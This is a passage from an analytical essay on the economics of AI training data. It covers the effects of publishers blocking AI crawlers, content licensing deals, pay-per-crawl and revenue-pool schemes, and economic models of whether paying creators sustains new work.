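Zhao and Berman's paper, earlier titled *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, is the main study of what happens to publishers that block AI crawlers. Of the 30 newspaper publishers it covers, 24 blocked them, on different dates. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare each blocking publisher's weekly visits with those of publishers that had not yet blocked or never did. They ended the comparison in May 2024, before AI Overviews could distort the result.

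Visits to sites fell by about 7% in the six weeks after they blocked crawlers. Three sources of traffic data gave estimates of 7.1%, 6.7% and 6.3%, but only the first was clearly different from zero. The third source tracked browsing by American households, so the loss of bot visits cannot explain the fall it recorded. PPC Land also quotes a 23.1% fall in monthly visits from the same research, but the paper's April 2026 version gives about 7%.

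Several checks support the result. Visits to the blocking publishers had not been falling relative to the others before the blocks, and a drop in visits did not predict a block. When the researchers assigned the publishers random blocking dates 50 times, none of the runs produced as large a fall. Nineteen of the 24 publishers changed only the AI crawler rules in their robots.txt that month.

The decline may be temporary and limited to famous news sites. After about 20 weeks, the estimate was still negative but no longer distinguishable from zero. Among the 500 largest news sites, the decline was 6.7% for the top 50 and a statistically uncertain 3.4% for the next 50, with no decline among the rest.

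It is also unclear why blocking would reduce traffic. Zhao and Berman think chatbots less often mentioned the newspapers that blocked crawlers, so fewer people visited them directly. But a block in late 2023 couldn't remove articles from models OpenAI had already trained, and chatbots sent publishers very few visitors then. A 7% fall within six weeks looks too fast for that explanation. The comparison group had only six publishers that never blocked, so some other change at the large newspapers could account for part of the fall.

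The study provides more evidence about readers than about new reporting. Zhao and Berman found that the share of job advertisements for editorial and content roles rose after ChatGPT appeared. Publishers also added interactive features to their pages, which are harder for a chatbot to reproduce, but did not publish more text. These trends cover publishers in general, so they don't show whether blocking crawlers helped any publisher keep its newsroom.

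### Why one refusal achieves little

A publisher might accept a loss of 7% if the refusal led an AI company to offer something in return. The company usually won't, because it has other sources. As in the example of the three court reports, removing one of several near-identical sources doesn't make a model worse.

Suppose ten newspapers report on the same regional courts, and each earns 100 from its website. A paper that blocks an AI company's crawlers loses 7 because it gets fewer visits. Access to the court news is worth 150 to the company, and any one paper can supply it. If all ten block the crawlers, the company pays them 150 in total, they let the crawlers back in, and their lost visits return.

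| What the papers do | Each paper that refuses | Each paper that stays open |
|---|---|---|
| None refuses | – | 100 |
| One refuses | 93 | 100 |
| Nine refuse, and the company pays the tenth 20 | 93 | 120 |
| All refuse and share 150 | 115 | – |

All ten would be better off refusing together than staying open. But each does better still by breaking away and selling alone, and the company would much rather pay one paper 20 than pay ten papers a total of 150. If two break away, they compete and the price drops towards zero. So probably nobody refuses, and each paper earns 100 instead of the 115 it could have had.

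A group can escape this if its members cannot easily leave. Patreon, where fans pay artists and writers directly, blocks known training crawlers across its whole platform but allows search crawlers, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Cloudflare tightens AI crawler controls for publishers*. No individual creator has to decide, and none loses search visitors by refusing alone. Cloudflare does something similar on a larger scale by blocking training crawlers by default for new customers who say they earn money from advertisements. Cloudflare, which serves a fifth of the web, also threatened to block Googlebot, and the big search companies cooperated within three months. The threat may have contributed, though Google was also under pressure from the CMA.

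Competition law limits what rival publishers may agree with each other, which makes it harder for them to organise. A regulator's rule or a licensing body avoids some of that difficulty.

A source with no close substitute can bargain with AI companies on its own. Cloudflare compares an AI system's knowledge to Swiss cheese, in which work that fills a hole is worth more than work that repeats what is already there. The only newspaper that covers a small town's council fills a hole, but the hole is small, so an AI company may do without it. The newspaper's advantage can also be short-lived, because the company can get the news from another site that rewrites the story. A lasting advantage probably requires a large body of work that others can't easily reproduce, such as a specialist archive or a forum with millions of personal accounts.

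### Taking work back out of a model

Blocking a crawler doesn't affect the articles a company has already copied or the models it has trained on them. Hutiri and colleagues add that later models may be trained on synthetic data that earlier ones generated, at which point nobody can trace the original makers. They conclude that a training opt-out forces people to choose between permanent consent and complete exclusion.

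Models built from separable parts would give people a third choice. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, works roughly like this:

1. The developer trains a base model on public data and shares it.
2. Each data owner trains an extra module on its own computers, then hands over the module and keeps the data.
3. The developer joins the modules to the base without training them all together. A routing component decides how much each one contributes to each piece of text.
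4. If an owner withdraws, the developer removes its module, and the rest of the model still works.

A newspaper could consent for a year and leave if the terms were poor. A hospital could let doctors, but not advertisers, use its module. The broader aim, called attribution-based control, is to let sources decide which outputs their data may support and let users choose which sources to rely on.

Attribution also takes much less computation with separable modules, because the developer can calculate Shapley values by switching modules on and off instead of training a new model for every combination of owners.

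Removing a module removes only what that module contributed. If other sites had rewritten the newspaper's stories and their pages were in the base model's training data, the model would still contain the facts. People whose data trained the base model cannot withdraw it at all. An owner also needs enough data to train a useful module, which suits a publisher or a photographers' cooperative better than one photographer. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can make them delete a module. Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid this design, because suppliers who can withdraw their data each year can use that to demand a higher price.

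Hutiri and colleagues propose checking consent at the time of each request by comparing what the user wants with conditions the rights holder has set. A singer might allow a private parody of her style but forbid its use in an advertisement. This would give artists some control over style, which copyright generally doesn't protect. The approach seems better suited to requests that name an artist or a work than to the many answers that draw a little from thousands of sources.

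### What everyone else loses

When websites block AI companies' crawlers, they may shut out other people too. Cloudflare's managed robots.txt disallows CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl, a free public archive that academics and small developers rely on. OpenAI can negotiate with a publisher if it needs the articles, but a university group that studies how news changes over time probably can't.

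Refusing access can also strengthen the companies that already have the most data. Cloudflare says Google has access to about twice as much information as the leading AI companies because sites can't risk blocking its crawler. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in that figure, but Google's advantage is real, and the new training opt-outs reduce it only if Google follows them.

How much the public loses depends on the kind of refusal. A robots.txt rule against GPTBot leaves the page open to every human reader, including someone who wants to check a chatbot's answer against it. A paywall or login shuts out many of those readers, and deleting the work shuts out all of them. Hutiri and colleagues report that creators are increasingly restricting access in these ways and deleting their work. A precise and reliable opt-out may therefore keep more knowledge public than no opt-out. Unsplash's photographers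 had no such opt-out, and many responded by uploading less.

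## Paying sources: licences, fees per use and revenue pools

A source that can block crawlers can also charge for access. Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, summarises a guide to payment models from Prebid, which makes open-source advertising software. An AI company can sign a contract with one publisher, pay for each page its crawler fetches, pay each time it uses a page, or share part of its revenue. Some companies have also paid for past copying after a lawsuit.

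The main schemes in late 2026 work like this:

| Scheme | What triggers payment | Who sets the price | Who receives it | Known sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed licence, such as OpenAI's with News Corp | A signed contract | The two companies | The publisher | Over $250 million in five years |
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl | A crawler fetching a page | The site's owner | The owner, after Cloudflare's cut | At least $0.001 a page |
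| Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace | Use in an AI answer | The publisher sets the terms | The publisher | Undisclosed |
| Google's "AI contribution" pilot | A "significant" contribution to an answer | Google | About 100 publishers | Each publisher sees only its own total |
| Internet Licensing Collective | Use in Yahoo's AI answers | The collective and Yahoo | The collective's members | Undisclosed |
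| Shutterstock's Contributor Fund | Inclusion in a dataset that Shutterstock sells | Shutterstock and the buyer | Photographers and other contributors | Under a cent per image in one survey |
| Bartz settlement | Anthropic's past downloading of pirated books | The two sides, with a judge's approval | Authors and publishers | $1.5 billion |

### Fixed licences with large publishers

News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed a contract with OpenAI in 2024. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports a second News Corp deal, with Meta, worth up to $50 million a year. Search Engine Journal reports that the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith agreed a $16 million deal with OpenAI. Many other deals have no public price. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) describes a multi-year licence that the magazine group's former chief executive disclosed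 in November.

OpenAI's contracts typically bundle the right to train on a publisher's archive with the right to show its current articles in ChatGPT. They also give the publisher access to OpenAI's tools. A single price for all this makes it hard to tell how much pays for existing work and how much for new work.

AI licensing deals seem to be shifting towards paying for new work. Rob Kelly, who keeps a list of 99 such deals, says in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. He now counts training as the emphasis in 40% to 50% of deals, with payment for use in answers becoming more common. Answers about current news need current articles, so publishers have to keep reporting to earn money from this use.

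A fixed fee doesn't rise or fall with the amount a publisher produces. If an AI company pays a newspaper group $10 million a year for five years, the group could lay off a court reporter in the second year and still collect the full amount, unless the contract sets a minimum output. The layoff would probably not reduce its licensing income until the contract came up for renewal.

Kelly calls licensing income "gravy, highly profitable", because the publisher has already paid for the articles. He thinks News Corp's $50 million a year from OpenAI could be more than most of its publications earn in profit. That makes the deal valuable to News Corp's owners, but they can keep the money without hiring anyone. News Corp's annual revenue is around $8.5 billion, so even the OpenAI and Meta deals together add only about 1%. The small newsroom in the first section, which needed a fixed 60 a year to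 stay open, would be much more likely to spend licence income on reporting.

Small newsrooms rarely get these contracts. Scott Purcell, who co-founded the independent publisher Man of Many, says in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that News Corp's deal is the exception. Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers have it worst, because they lack the big groups' lawyers but are too established to be satisfied with exposure. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that even a licensing market that worked well could not reach most of the content that models train on.

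A few contracts tie payment to use. Reach, which publishes the *Mirror* and the *Express*, signed a usage-based deal for Amazon's Nova models and Alexa assistant. Yelp's deal with OpenAI includes a button that lets someone who asks ChatGPT for a plumber request a quote through Yelp. The button brings back some of the customers Yelp might have lost to AI answers, which may be worth more to it than a fee. This arrangement suits sources that sell something besides information, so it wouldn't suit a local newspaper.

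### The Bartz settlement

In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims in the Bartz case, the largest known payment. Datamation's *Publishers Launch Payment System to Make AI Companies Pay for Content* describes the sum as a record. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026).

The settlement covers about 480,000 books, so each brings in a little over $3,000 before legal costs, regardless of how much Claude learned from it. By default, the author and publisher of most trade books split this evenly, which would leave the author with around $1,500. To qualify, a book had to be in the pirated collections that Anthropic downloaded, and its copyright had to be registered in time.

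The settlement covers a closed list of books, so an author's next novel will earn nothing from it. It resembles the fixed payment of 30 for the archive in the photographer's example, which left her better off but gave her no reason to take another picture. The settlement also releases Anthropic only from claims about its past conduct and doesn't license future training.

Judge Alsup had also ruled that Anthropic could legally buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans, which left developers a much cheaper option. An author with a 10% royalty earns $3 when a developer buys one $30 hardback. The $1,500 is therefore a poor guide to what authors can expect from training on their next books.

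The settlement may help new work indirectly, by making piracy so expensive that developers prefer to buy licences. But licence prices based on the risk of being sued will fall if courts keep ruling for developers.

### Charging for each crawl

Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl charges crawlers for visiting a website. According to Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl*, the site's owner chooses which crawlers to charge and how much. A crawler accepts the price in its request's header, which carries instructions for the server. Cloudflare then delivers the page, bills the crawler's operator and pays the owner through Stripe, a payments company.

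Site owners can match every charge in Cloudflare's scheme to a crawler's visit in their own records, so they don't have to trust the AI company's figures. But Cloudflare has not published its share of the payment or named any crawler that pays. Prebid's guide describes the service as still in closed beta, open only to invited customers.

At the minimum price of $0.001 a fetch, a million fetches would bring in $1,000. Suppose the Millbrook newspaper spent $200 on its story about the pool, and 20 AI crawlers fetched the story ten times each. The newspaper would earn 20 cents. To cover its costs, it would have to charge $1 a fetch, and at that price most of the crawlers would probably use the council's website instead.

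A crawler can also keep a copy and use it repeatedly. Anthony Katsur, who runs the IAB Tech Lab, a standards body for online advertising, told Digiday that one crawl could supply 10,000 answers. At the minimum price, the publisher would earn a hundred-thousandth of a cent per answer. Katsur says crawlers do revisit pages, but not often enough to earn a publisher much.

Cloudflare's data suggest that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit. A company that had to pay for each crawl would cut those visits first. Most of the remaining fees would then go to new and updated pages, which is a better incentive to keep writing, although the total would be smaller.

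### Charging for each use

Cloudflare announced in Conroy's *Making AI search smarter* that it was turning Pay Per Crawl into Pay Per Use, because a page may be crawled once and cited in thousands of answers, or crawled repeatedly and never used. Ceramic.ai, a search company, pays participating publishers when their pages appear in its results. You.com lets AI agents buy individual pieces of premium content as they need them. Conroy calls the work an experiment and gives no payment amounts.

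Publishers in the Ceramic trial also see which questions led to their pages and which passages appeared. This could be useful even if the fees are small. If the Millbrook newspaper learned that people kept asking about planning applications and found little, it would know what to report on next.

Microsoft's *Building toward a sustainable content economy for the agentic web* describes a voluntary marketplace in which publishers set the licensing terms and AI developers choose content for particular kinds of answer. Publishers are paid according to "delivered value" and receive reports on use. Microsoft says it designed the marketplace with publishers including the Associated Press, Business Insider and Condé Nast, and began with its own Copilot assistant.

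Microsoft also wants AI companies and publishers to agree on what anyone may use for free. Axios' *Microsoft wants to build the infrastructure behind the AI internet* (2026) gives the time of sunset as an example. That seems reasonable, since nobody needs an incentive to publish a sunset time. The swimming pool's Sunday closure is an equally short fact, but a reporter had to find it out. If every fact that fits in a sentence is free, a local newspaper might not earn much from the marketplace.

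Some companies also consider the value of the question when paying sources. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for independent websites, describes this "pay-per-value" model in Digiday's *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?* as close to a revenue share, and compares it to music royalties. Suppose an AI company earns 10 cents from each answer about mortgages and half a cent from each answer about council meetings, and gives sources 20%. Over a thousand answers, the mortgage article would earn $20 and the council report $1. A publisher would earn more by producing new work on either subject, but one choosing between them would write about mortgages.

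The problem of the court reporter whose story other sites rewrote arises again when fees are charged per use. If the search system retrieves a rewritten version, the fee goes to the site that rewrote it. With fees per use, unlike fees per crawl, publishers must also trust the buyer's count unless the buyer lets someone audit it.

### Google's monthly figure

Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, report that Google has been testing payments to websites that contribute "significantly" to answers in Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google has avoided the large lump-sum licences that OpenAI signed with news publishers. The programme has attracted more small and mid-sized publishers than large ones, including some outside news. Google is paying about 100 publishers, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital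 Publishers for AI Overviews*.

A publisher that joins the programme sees an extra panel in Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners. The panel shows monthly sums, including some from past months, but not how Google calculated them. Publishers can leave at any time. Google says the programme is an early pilot to learn how best to reward high-quality content.

In principle, the trigger rewards new work. Press Gazette reported that Google told British policymakers the pilot is for websites that contribute to the "freshness and factuality" of answers, so an old article that adds nothing fresh should earn less than a new one. But a publisher can respond to this incentive only if it knows what earns the money. Suppose the Millbrook newspaper receives $400 in May and $700 in June, when it ran an investigation into the council's accounts and a long list of summer fairs. It cannot tell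 which of them earned the extra $300, or whether Google changed the rate.

Google decides what counts as a contribution, what it is worth and whether to continue the programme. A publisher that objects can only leave, though the new opt-out from AI features makes the threat of leaving slightly stronger. Critics told Davies and Guaglione that the programme looks more like legal cover than a meaningful source of income.

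Google has also said that it pays for "specialised, non-public content" and that deals of this kind are the most likely to last. This preference makes commercial sense, because the owner of a database that crawlers can't reach has something to sell. It also gives sources a reason to take work off the open web, where readers can now use that work to check what a chatbot tells them.

### A share of revenue

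The Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), a nonprofit run by publishers, launched in November 2026 with Yahoo's AI search engine, Scout, as its first customer. More than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms belong to it, according to *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). The collective grew out of the RSL Collective, whose Really Simple Licensing standard lets a website state its terms in a form that crawlers can read.

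Yahoo pays one fee for a blanket licence to everything in a content-licensing collective. Collective licensing is attractive, according to the Reuters Institute, because a few AI developers would otherwise need hundreds of thousands of separate deals. The collective's co-founder, Doug Leeds, declined to say how much Yahoo pays (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). He said the fee is a percentage of the licensee's revenue, and that the percentage rises as revenue grows, so new companies can start cheaply.

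The collective then divides the money according to use. In general, a source's payment from a revenue pool is

payout = *s* × *R* × *u*/*U*

where *R* is the AI product's revenue, *s* is the share of revenue set aside for sources, *u* is the number of counted uses of one source's work and *U* is the total for all sources. As an illustration, a licensee with $10 million in revenue that pays 20% creates a pool of $2 million. A source with 0.05% of the uses receives $1,000.

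How much a publisher earns depends heavily on how the collective counts uses. According to Guaglione's account of the rules, quoted by Deck (2026) in Nieman Lab, payment depends on how the AI product used the content and whether it credited the publisher. Checking a fact against an article may earn the publisher less than displaying detailed election results and naming the Associated Press as the source.

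Suppose a $2 million pool covers 100 million uses, half of them displays that count four times and half of them fact checks that count once, for a weighted total of 250 million. A source with 50,000 fact checks would get 0.02% of the pool, or $400. A source with 50,000 displays would get 0.08%, or $1,600. If every use counted equally, each would get $1,000. The AI product's design determines whether an article is displayed or only used to check a fact, so a source's payment depends on that design as well as on the source's work.

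New work raises a source's payment. If every use counts equally, the source with 50,000 uses earns about 2 cents per use, so a new article with 1,000 uses would bring in about $20. That $20 comes out of other sources' payments unless the article also helps the AI product earn more. If every source published 2% more and got 2% more uses while the product's revenue stayed the same, no source would be paid more.

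Payments from a revenue pool stay small until AI products with large revenues join it. A source with 0.05% of uses would need a pool of $120 million to cover the $60,000 cost of one reporter. If licensees paid 20% of their revenue into the pool, it would take $600 million in revenue, from one licensee or several together, to reach that size.

A generous share of revenue pays publishers little if the revenue is small. ProRata, which runs an answer engine called Gist.ai, promises publishers half of its revenue and uses attribution algorithms to divide the money. This revenue comes from advertisements beside the answers, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn’t Going to Pay for Content* (2026). As far as Kelly knew in September 2026, ProRata's publishers had not yet received any money.

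People who stand to gain have produced much larger estimates. A representative of the RSL Collective told publishers, in WAN-IFRA's *RSL’s AI use compensation plan for news* (2026), that AI was a "$100 billion opportunity" for them. Mather Economics, an analytics firm that works for publishers, estimated that collective licensing could bring them 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. It based the estimate on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and on research into how models improve with more training data.

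Such a calculation can at best estimate what all the data are worth together. Each company would pay much less than that if it could do without any one of the sources, as with the ten newspapers that reported on the same courts. RSL's partnerships were also non-exclusive, according to Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL’s AI content*, so a big publisher could join the collective and still sell separately.

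The comparison with Spotify has another weakness. A streaming service needs the record company's permission because it can't replace a song with a paraphrase. An AI company can usually paraphrase an article, and in many cases the law doesn't require it to pay. Unless the law requires payment or sources can effectively block access, paying the ILC is largely a matter of choice.

### How much reaches the people who make the work

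Apart from the Bartz settlement, all the schemes so far pay publishers or website owners. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, describes the legal reason in Europe. The opt-out in Article 4 lets whoever holds the rights demand a licence, and a writer or musician may have signed those rights over to a publisher or record label years ago.

Intermediaries also take a share. A licensing agent might charge 10%, according to News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025). If a photo agency received the $1,000 from the revenue pool, paid its agent 10% and passed on half of the rest, its photographers would share $450.

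Shutterstock started its Contributor Fund in 2022, when the company was selling images to OpenAI for training. It negotiates the sales and pays contributors in proportion to how much of their work is in the datasets. Shutterstock told Bloomberg that licensing to AI developers brought in $104 million in 2023. In an informal survey of contributors by the photographer Robert Kneschke, the first payout came to less than one US cent per image.

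Unlike the fixed fee for the regional photographer's archive, the fund rewards new work, because new pictures can go into later datasets. But she needed $20 for each new set to keep working. If a set contained 40 pictures and each earned a full cent twice a year, the set would earn 80 cents a year and take 25 years to reach $20. The fund therefore passes one of the first section's four tests, the link to new work, but clearly fails the one on size.

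Reddit doesn't share its licence income with the people who write its posts. In the prospectus for its 2024 stock-market listing, it reported data-licensing contracts worth a total of $203 million over two to three years, with at least $66.4 million expected in 2024. Reddit had about 73 million daily users at the time, so the expected 2024 income came to about 90 cents each. Reddit separately pays some users when readers reward their posts, and it let some users and moderators buy shares at the listing price, but neither gave them part of the licence fees.

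Stack Overflow signed agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024 but did not publish the price, and its contributors received no share. Some deleted or changed their old answers in protest, and the site restored the answers and suspended accounts. The number of new questions has kept falling sharply since. The income may have helped keep the archive online, but it gave programmers no new reason to ask or answer questions.

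Passing on 90 cents a year wouldn't have changed much for most of Reddit's users either, and a payment that small might feel insulting to someone who spent an evening helping a stranger with a tenancy dispute. It could make more sense to support the community collectively, as nmvg suggested, or to pay larger sums to the few people who do much of the work.

Through Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation sells large users a fast, reliable feed of Wikipedia's content, with support. It charges for this service rather than for permission, because the text is free for anyone to reuse. Google became a paying customer in 2022, and in January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity among its partners.

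Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's paid data service, brought in a little over $3 million in the year to June 2024, out of the foundation's total income of around $185 million. Editors receive none of it directly, and the fees depend on the service a customer buys rather than on how many articles volunteers write. The money helps to run the site, which editors need, but it doesn't bring back readers, and being read is most of what editors get in return for their work.

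European proposals are meant to get more of the money to individuals. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam have examined levies on AI companies and "residual" rights to payment, which an author would keep after signing over the copyright. The French AI company Mistral has also called for a European levy, and Open Future has proposed a collective payment tied to model training. Any of these could raise authors' share, but whether authors would then write more depends on how the money is divided. A payment for everything an author ever published would again mostly reward old work.

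### Whether payment has led to more work

No study appears to measure whether AI payments have led people to produce more work. Most of the schemes are too new, and their operators publish sums or membership numbers, if anything, rather than counts of new articles or pictures. The best evidence comes from earlier attempts to pay people for similar work.

Canada's arrangement with Google comes close to paying for new work, because publishers' shares depend on how many full-time journalists they employ. According to ima.press' *Collective bargaining models*, Google pledged C$100 million a year for five years. Online and print publishers receive 63%, private broadcasters 30% and the public broadcaster CBC 7%. Publishers receive an average of about C$17,000 per journalist.

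If a reporter costs C$70,000 and the payment is C$17,000, she needs to bring in only C$53,000 from other sources to cover her cost. That could persuade some newspapers to hire. But the total is fixed, so if every outlet employed 10% more journalists, the payment per journalist would fall to about C$15,500. The scheme also rewards having a journalist on staff, whatever she writes, and we can't tell from the average payment how many jobs would have existed without it. Meta responded to the same Canadian law by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in the country, so publishers lost readers from those platforms as well as any payment from Meta.

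Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, adopted in 2021, allowed the government to force a platform into arbitration over payments to news publishers. Google and Meta signed deals to avoid that. Rod Sims, who led the regulator that designed the code, put their value at around A$200 million a year. The contracts are secret, so this is only an estimate, and Sims has a stake in the law's reputation.

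The Australian Broadcasting Corporation used its share of the money to employ more than 50 journalists in regional areas. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals, and a few months later the media company Nine said it would cut up to 200 jobs, blaming both the loss of Meta's money and a weak advertising market. The code did not require publishers to spend the money on reporting, and no one can observe how much journalism Australia would have produced without it.

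Controlled comparisons exist for other kinds of payment. *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization* (Sun and Zhu, 2013) studied a Chinese website that began offering bloggers half of the ad income from their pages. It compared 4.4 million posts by bloggers who joined the programme and bloggers who didn't. The share of popular content rose about 13 percentage points more among those who joined, and about half of that increase came from a shift towards the stock market, celebrities and salacious subjects. The quality of their posts also improved.

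This is encouraging evidence that creators respond to a share of revenue, but people who choose to join a payment scheme may already be more ambitious than those who don't. The shift in subjects matters for AI developers too, because a revenue pool divided by use could pay for many more posts about celebrities, which are already widely available to models, and few about council meetings.

*Copyrights and Creativity* (Giorcelli and Moser, 2020) provides a cleaner test. Napoleon's victories brought copyright to some Italian states earlier than others, for reasons unrelated to music. Composers in the states with copyright could charge when theatres repeated their operas, much as a publisher might charge for each use of an article. Those states then produced more new operas, and more that remained popular. Payment for later use can therefore raise output, at least when users can't avoid the fee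 by using a paraphrase.

*Knowledge Market Design* (Chen, Ho and Kim, 2010) reports a field experiment on Google Answers, a service where people paid researchers to answer questions. Higher prices produced longer answers but not better ones. Paying sources by the number of words an AI system retrieves could likewise make their work longer without making it better.

Guaglione (2026), in *USA Today Co. is reformatting content to attract more AI licensing deals*, reports that the newspaper group is testing new formats for AI bots. Reformatting may make existing articles easier for an AI system to use and so increase their share of a revenue pool. A payment formula that counts only uses would pay the same for a use gained this way as for one gained by sending a reporter to a council meeting, which costs much more.

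Google's pilot could supply the missing evidence on whether AI payments lead publishers to produce more original work. It would need to invite a random selection of the publishers that wanted to join, admit the rest a year later, and compare how much original work each group published in the meantime. Counting jobs as well as articles would help, because AI tools make it easy to publish more pages without doing more reporting. A second group could receive the same money with an explanation of which articles earned it, which would test whether publishers need to see how payments are calculated before they respond to them.

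## Economic models of whether payment sustains human work

The example of the regional photographer weighing up a payment for each new set assumed that nothing around her would change. In practice, her agency might change its prices once it starts paying her, other photographers might accept less, and the AI company might buy its pictures elsewhere. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of such reactions. The models reach different conclusions about whether payment keeps people working, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what creators can change and who sets the price.

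### How payment can cost a creator her sales

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a site that sells pictures by two creators, one better than the other. The site also trains an image generator on their work, as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do. It sets one price for the creators' pictures and another for AI pictures. Customers with different tastes buy a picture from one of the creators, a made-to-order AI picture, or nothing. Each creator bears a cost to stay on the site, and if she leaves, the site can no longer train on her pictures.

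The researchers compare two arrangements. In the first, creators have to accept training and receive only a share of their own sales. In the second, they can refuse, and those who accept also divide a share of the AI's revenue equally. If both accept, each creator's income is

*V* = *a*(*DP* + *A*/2)

where *a* is the creators' share of revenue, *D* is the number of customers who buy her pictures, *P* is their price and *A* is the revenue from AI pictures. Suppose *a* is one half and the AI earns 0.4. A creator with no customers still receives 0.5 × 0.4/2 = 0.1. If staying on the site costs her 0.05, she stays.

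Without the AI payment, the weaker creator would leave if nobody bought her pictures, so the site has to keep the price of creators' pictures low enough to attract some buyers. With the payment, she stays even without sales, so the site can raise that price and move customers to the AI.

The table applies the formulas to one of the paper's examples, in which creators receive 30% of revenue. Their pictures have quality 0.7 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. All amounts are per customer.

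| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of an AI picture | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Customers who buy from the weaker creator | 4.9% | 0% |
| Customers who buy from the stronger creator | 34.9% | 7.5% |
| Customers who buy from the AI | 60.2% | 92.5% |
| Weaker creator's income | 0.005 | 0.076 |
| Stronger creator's income | 0.037 | 0.090 |
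| Site's profit | 0.429 | 0.389 |
| Customers' gain (value minus price) | 0.062 | 0.003 |
| Total gain, after creators' costs | 0.519 | 0.544 |

Without payment, the weaker creator's income only just covers her cost of staying. If the site raised the price of her pictures from 0.35 to 0.36, her customers would fall from 4.9% to 4% and she would leave. Payment removes this limit on the price. It doesn't give the site more data, since both creators supply their pictures either way. The AI's quality and price are also the same in both columns.

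Payment benefits creators. It also produces a net gain for creators, customers and the site combined, because more customers get a picture that fits their taste exactly. Customers lose because creators' pictures cost more and the site charges the full value of an AI picture. The site also loses, so in this example it would pay creators only if the law required it. If staying cost creators twice as much, the site would be better off paying them, because keeping them through sales would cost it more.

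The effect grows as the AI improves. With payment, the AI takes every customer once its pictures match the stronger creator's in quality, and both creators then earn money only from training payments. The AI makes fewer sales if it is hard to control with prompts. In the example, the weaker creator would get customers back if the effort of writing prompts reduced a picture's value to customers by more than 0.36, or about two thirds.

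The model's result depends heavily on there being only two creators. If the weaker one left, the site's profit would fall from 0.429 to at most 0.086, so the site has a strong reason to protect her sales. On a site as big as Unsplash, almost no contributor could do any harm by leaving on their own. Such a site has little reason to protect one person's sales even if it pays her nothing, so paying her would not remove any protection. Luo and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, which is that a site with permanent rights to old pictures loses less when a creator leaves.

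The number and quality of each creator's pictures are also fixed, so she can only stay or leave. The researchers therefore leave open whether payment would sustain new work.

### When creators decide how much to make

*Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a platform where creators choose how much good work to make and whether to share it with the platform's AI. More human work brings more visitors to the platform, and more shared work makes the AI better. Visitors divide their attention between the creators and the AI according to quality. The platform gives creators a share of the AI's revenue in proportion to the work they contributed.

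Suppose all the creators are alike and the AI's quality is twice that of their work combined. The AI then takes two thirds of the attention. With the paper's default settings for how costs and visitor numbers respond, the formulas give these results:

| Creators' share of AI revenue | Creators' share of all revenue | Work each creator makes, compared with no AI | Platform's income from the AI, compared with total revenue without AI |
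|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 21% | 19% |
| 30% | 53% | 41% | 23% |
| 50% | 67% | 56% | 21% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The model in the first row assumes that the platform can use people's work without asking, since nobody would share it for free. Payment clearly sustains work in this model. But the platform earns most when it gives creators 30% of its AI revenue, and at that rate they produce less than half of what they would have produced without AI. Their output would be restored only if the platform gave them all the AI revenue.

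The platform pays creators because visitors come only for human work, so it would lose visitors without that work. Keinan and Ben-Porat justify this assumption about visitors by pointing to users' preference for originality. If people came for the AI, the platform would have less reason to pay creators.

Getting people's consent takes far less money than keeping them working. A creator agrees to share her work when the platform offers her a share of the AI's revenue larger than her share of the total quality available, counting the AI built from everyone else's work. In the example, a creator who makes 40% of the human work would require 18% of the AI's revenue, while one who makes 5% would accept anything above 2%. The large creator requires more because her work would make the AI a noticeably stronger rival to her.

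Small creators can therefore lose when each accepts an offer that looks reasonable. Suppose 20 equal creators would keep all the revenue if they all refused. If the platform offers 10% of the AI's revenue, each does better by accepting, whatever the others do. Once they all accept, they receive 40% of total revenue between them. The ten newspapers that could not hold out together faced the same problem. The more creators there are, the smaller the share needed to get them all to accept.

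### One buyer that sets the prices

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) finds that copyright may not solve this problem, even when owners can refuse an unfair price and negotiating costs nothing. In its model, one AI company buys from many creators and sets the price. More effort makes a creator's work more accurate, and the company pays for each unit of effort, measured by quality checks.

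Suppose a creator's work is entirely original, so that each unit of effort adds 1 to the value of the AI. An effort of *h* costs her *h*²/2, so the next unit costs her *h*. The best outcome overall is *h* = 1, where the next unit costs what it adds. To get an effort of *h*, the company has to pay *h* per unit, or *h*² in total, so its profit is *h* − *h*². That is highest at *h* = 0.5, where the company pays half what each unit is worth and gets half the best amount of effort.

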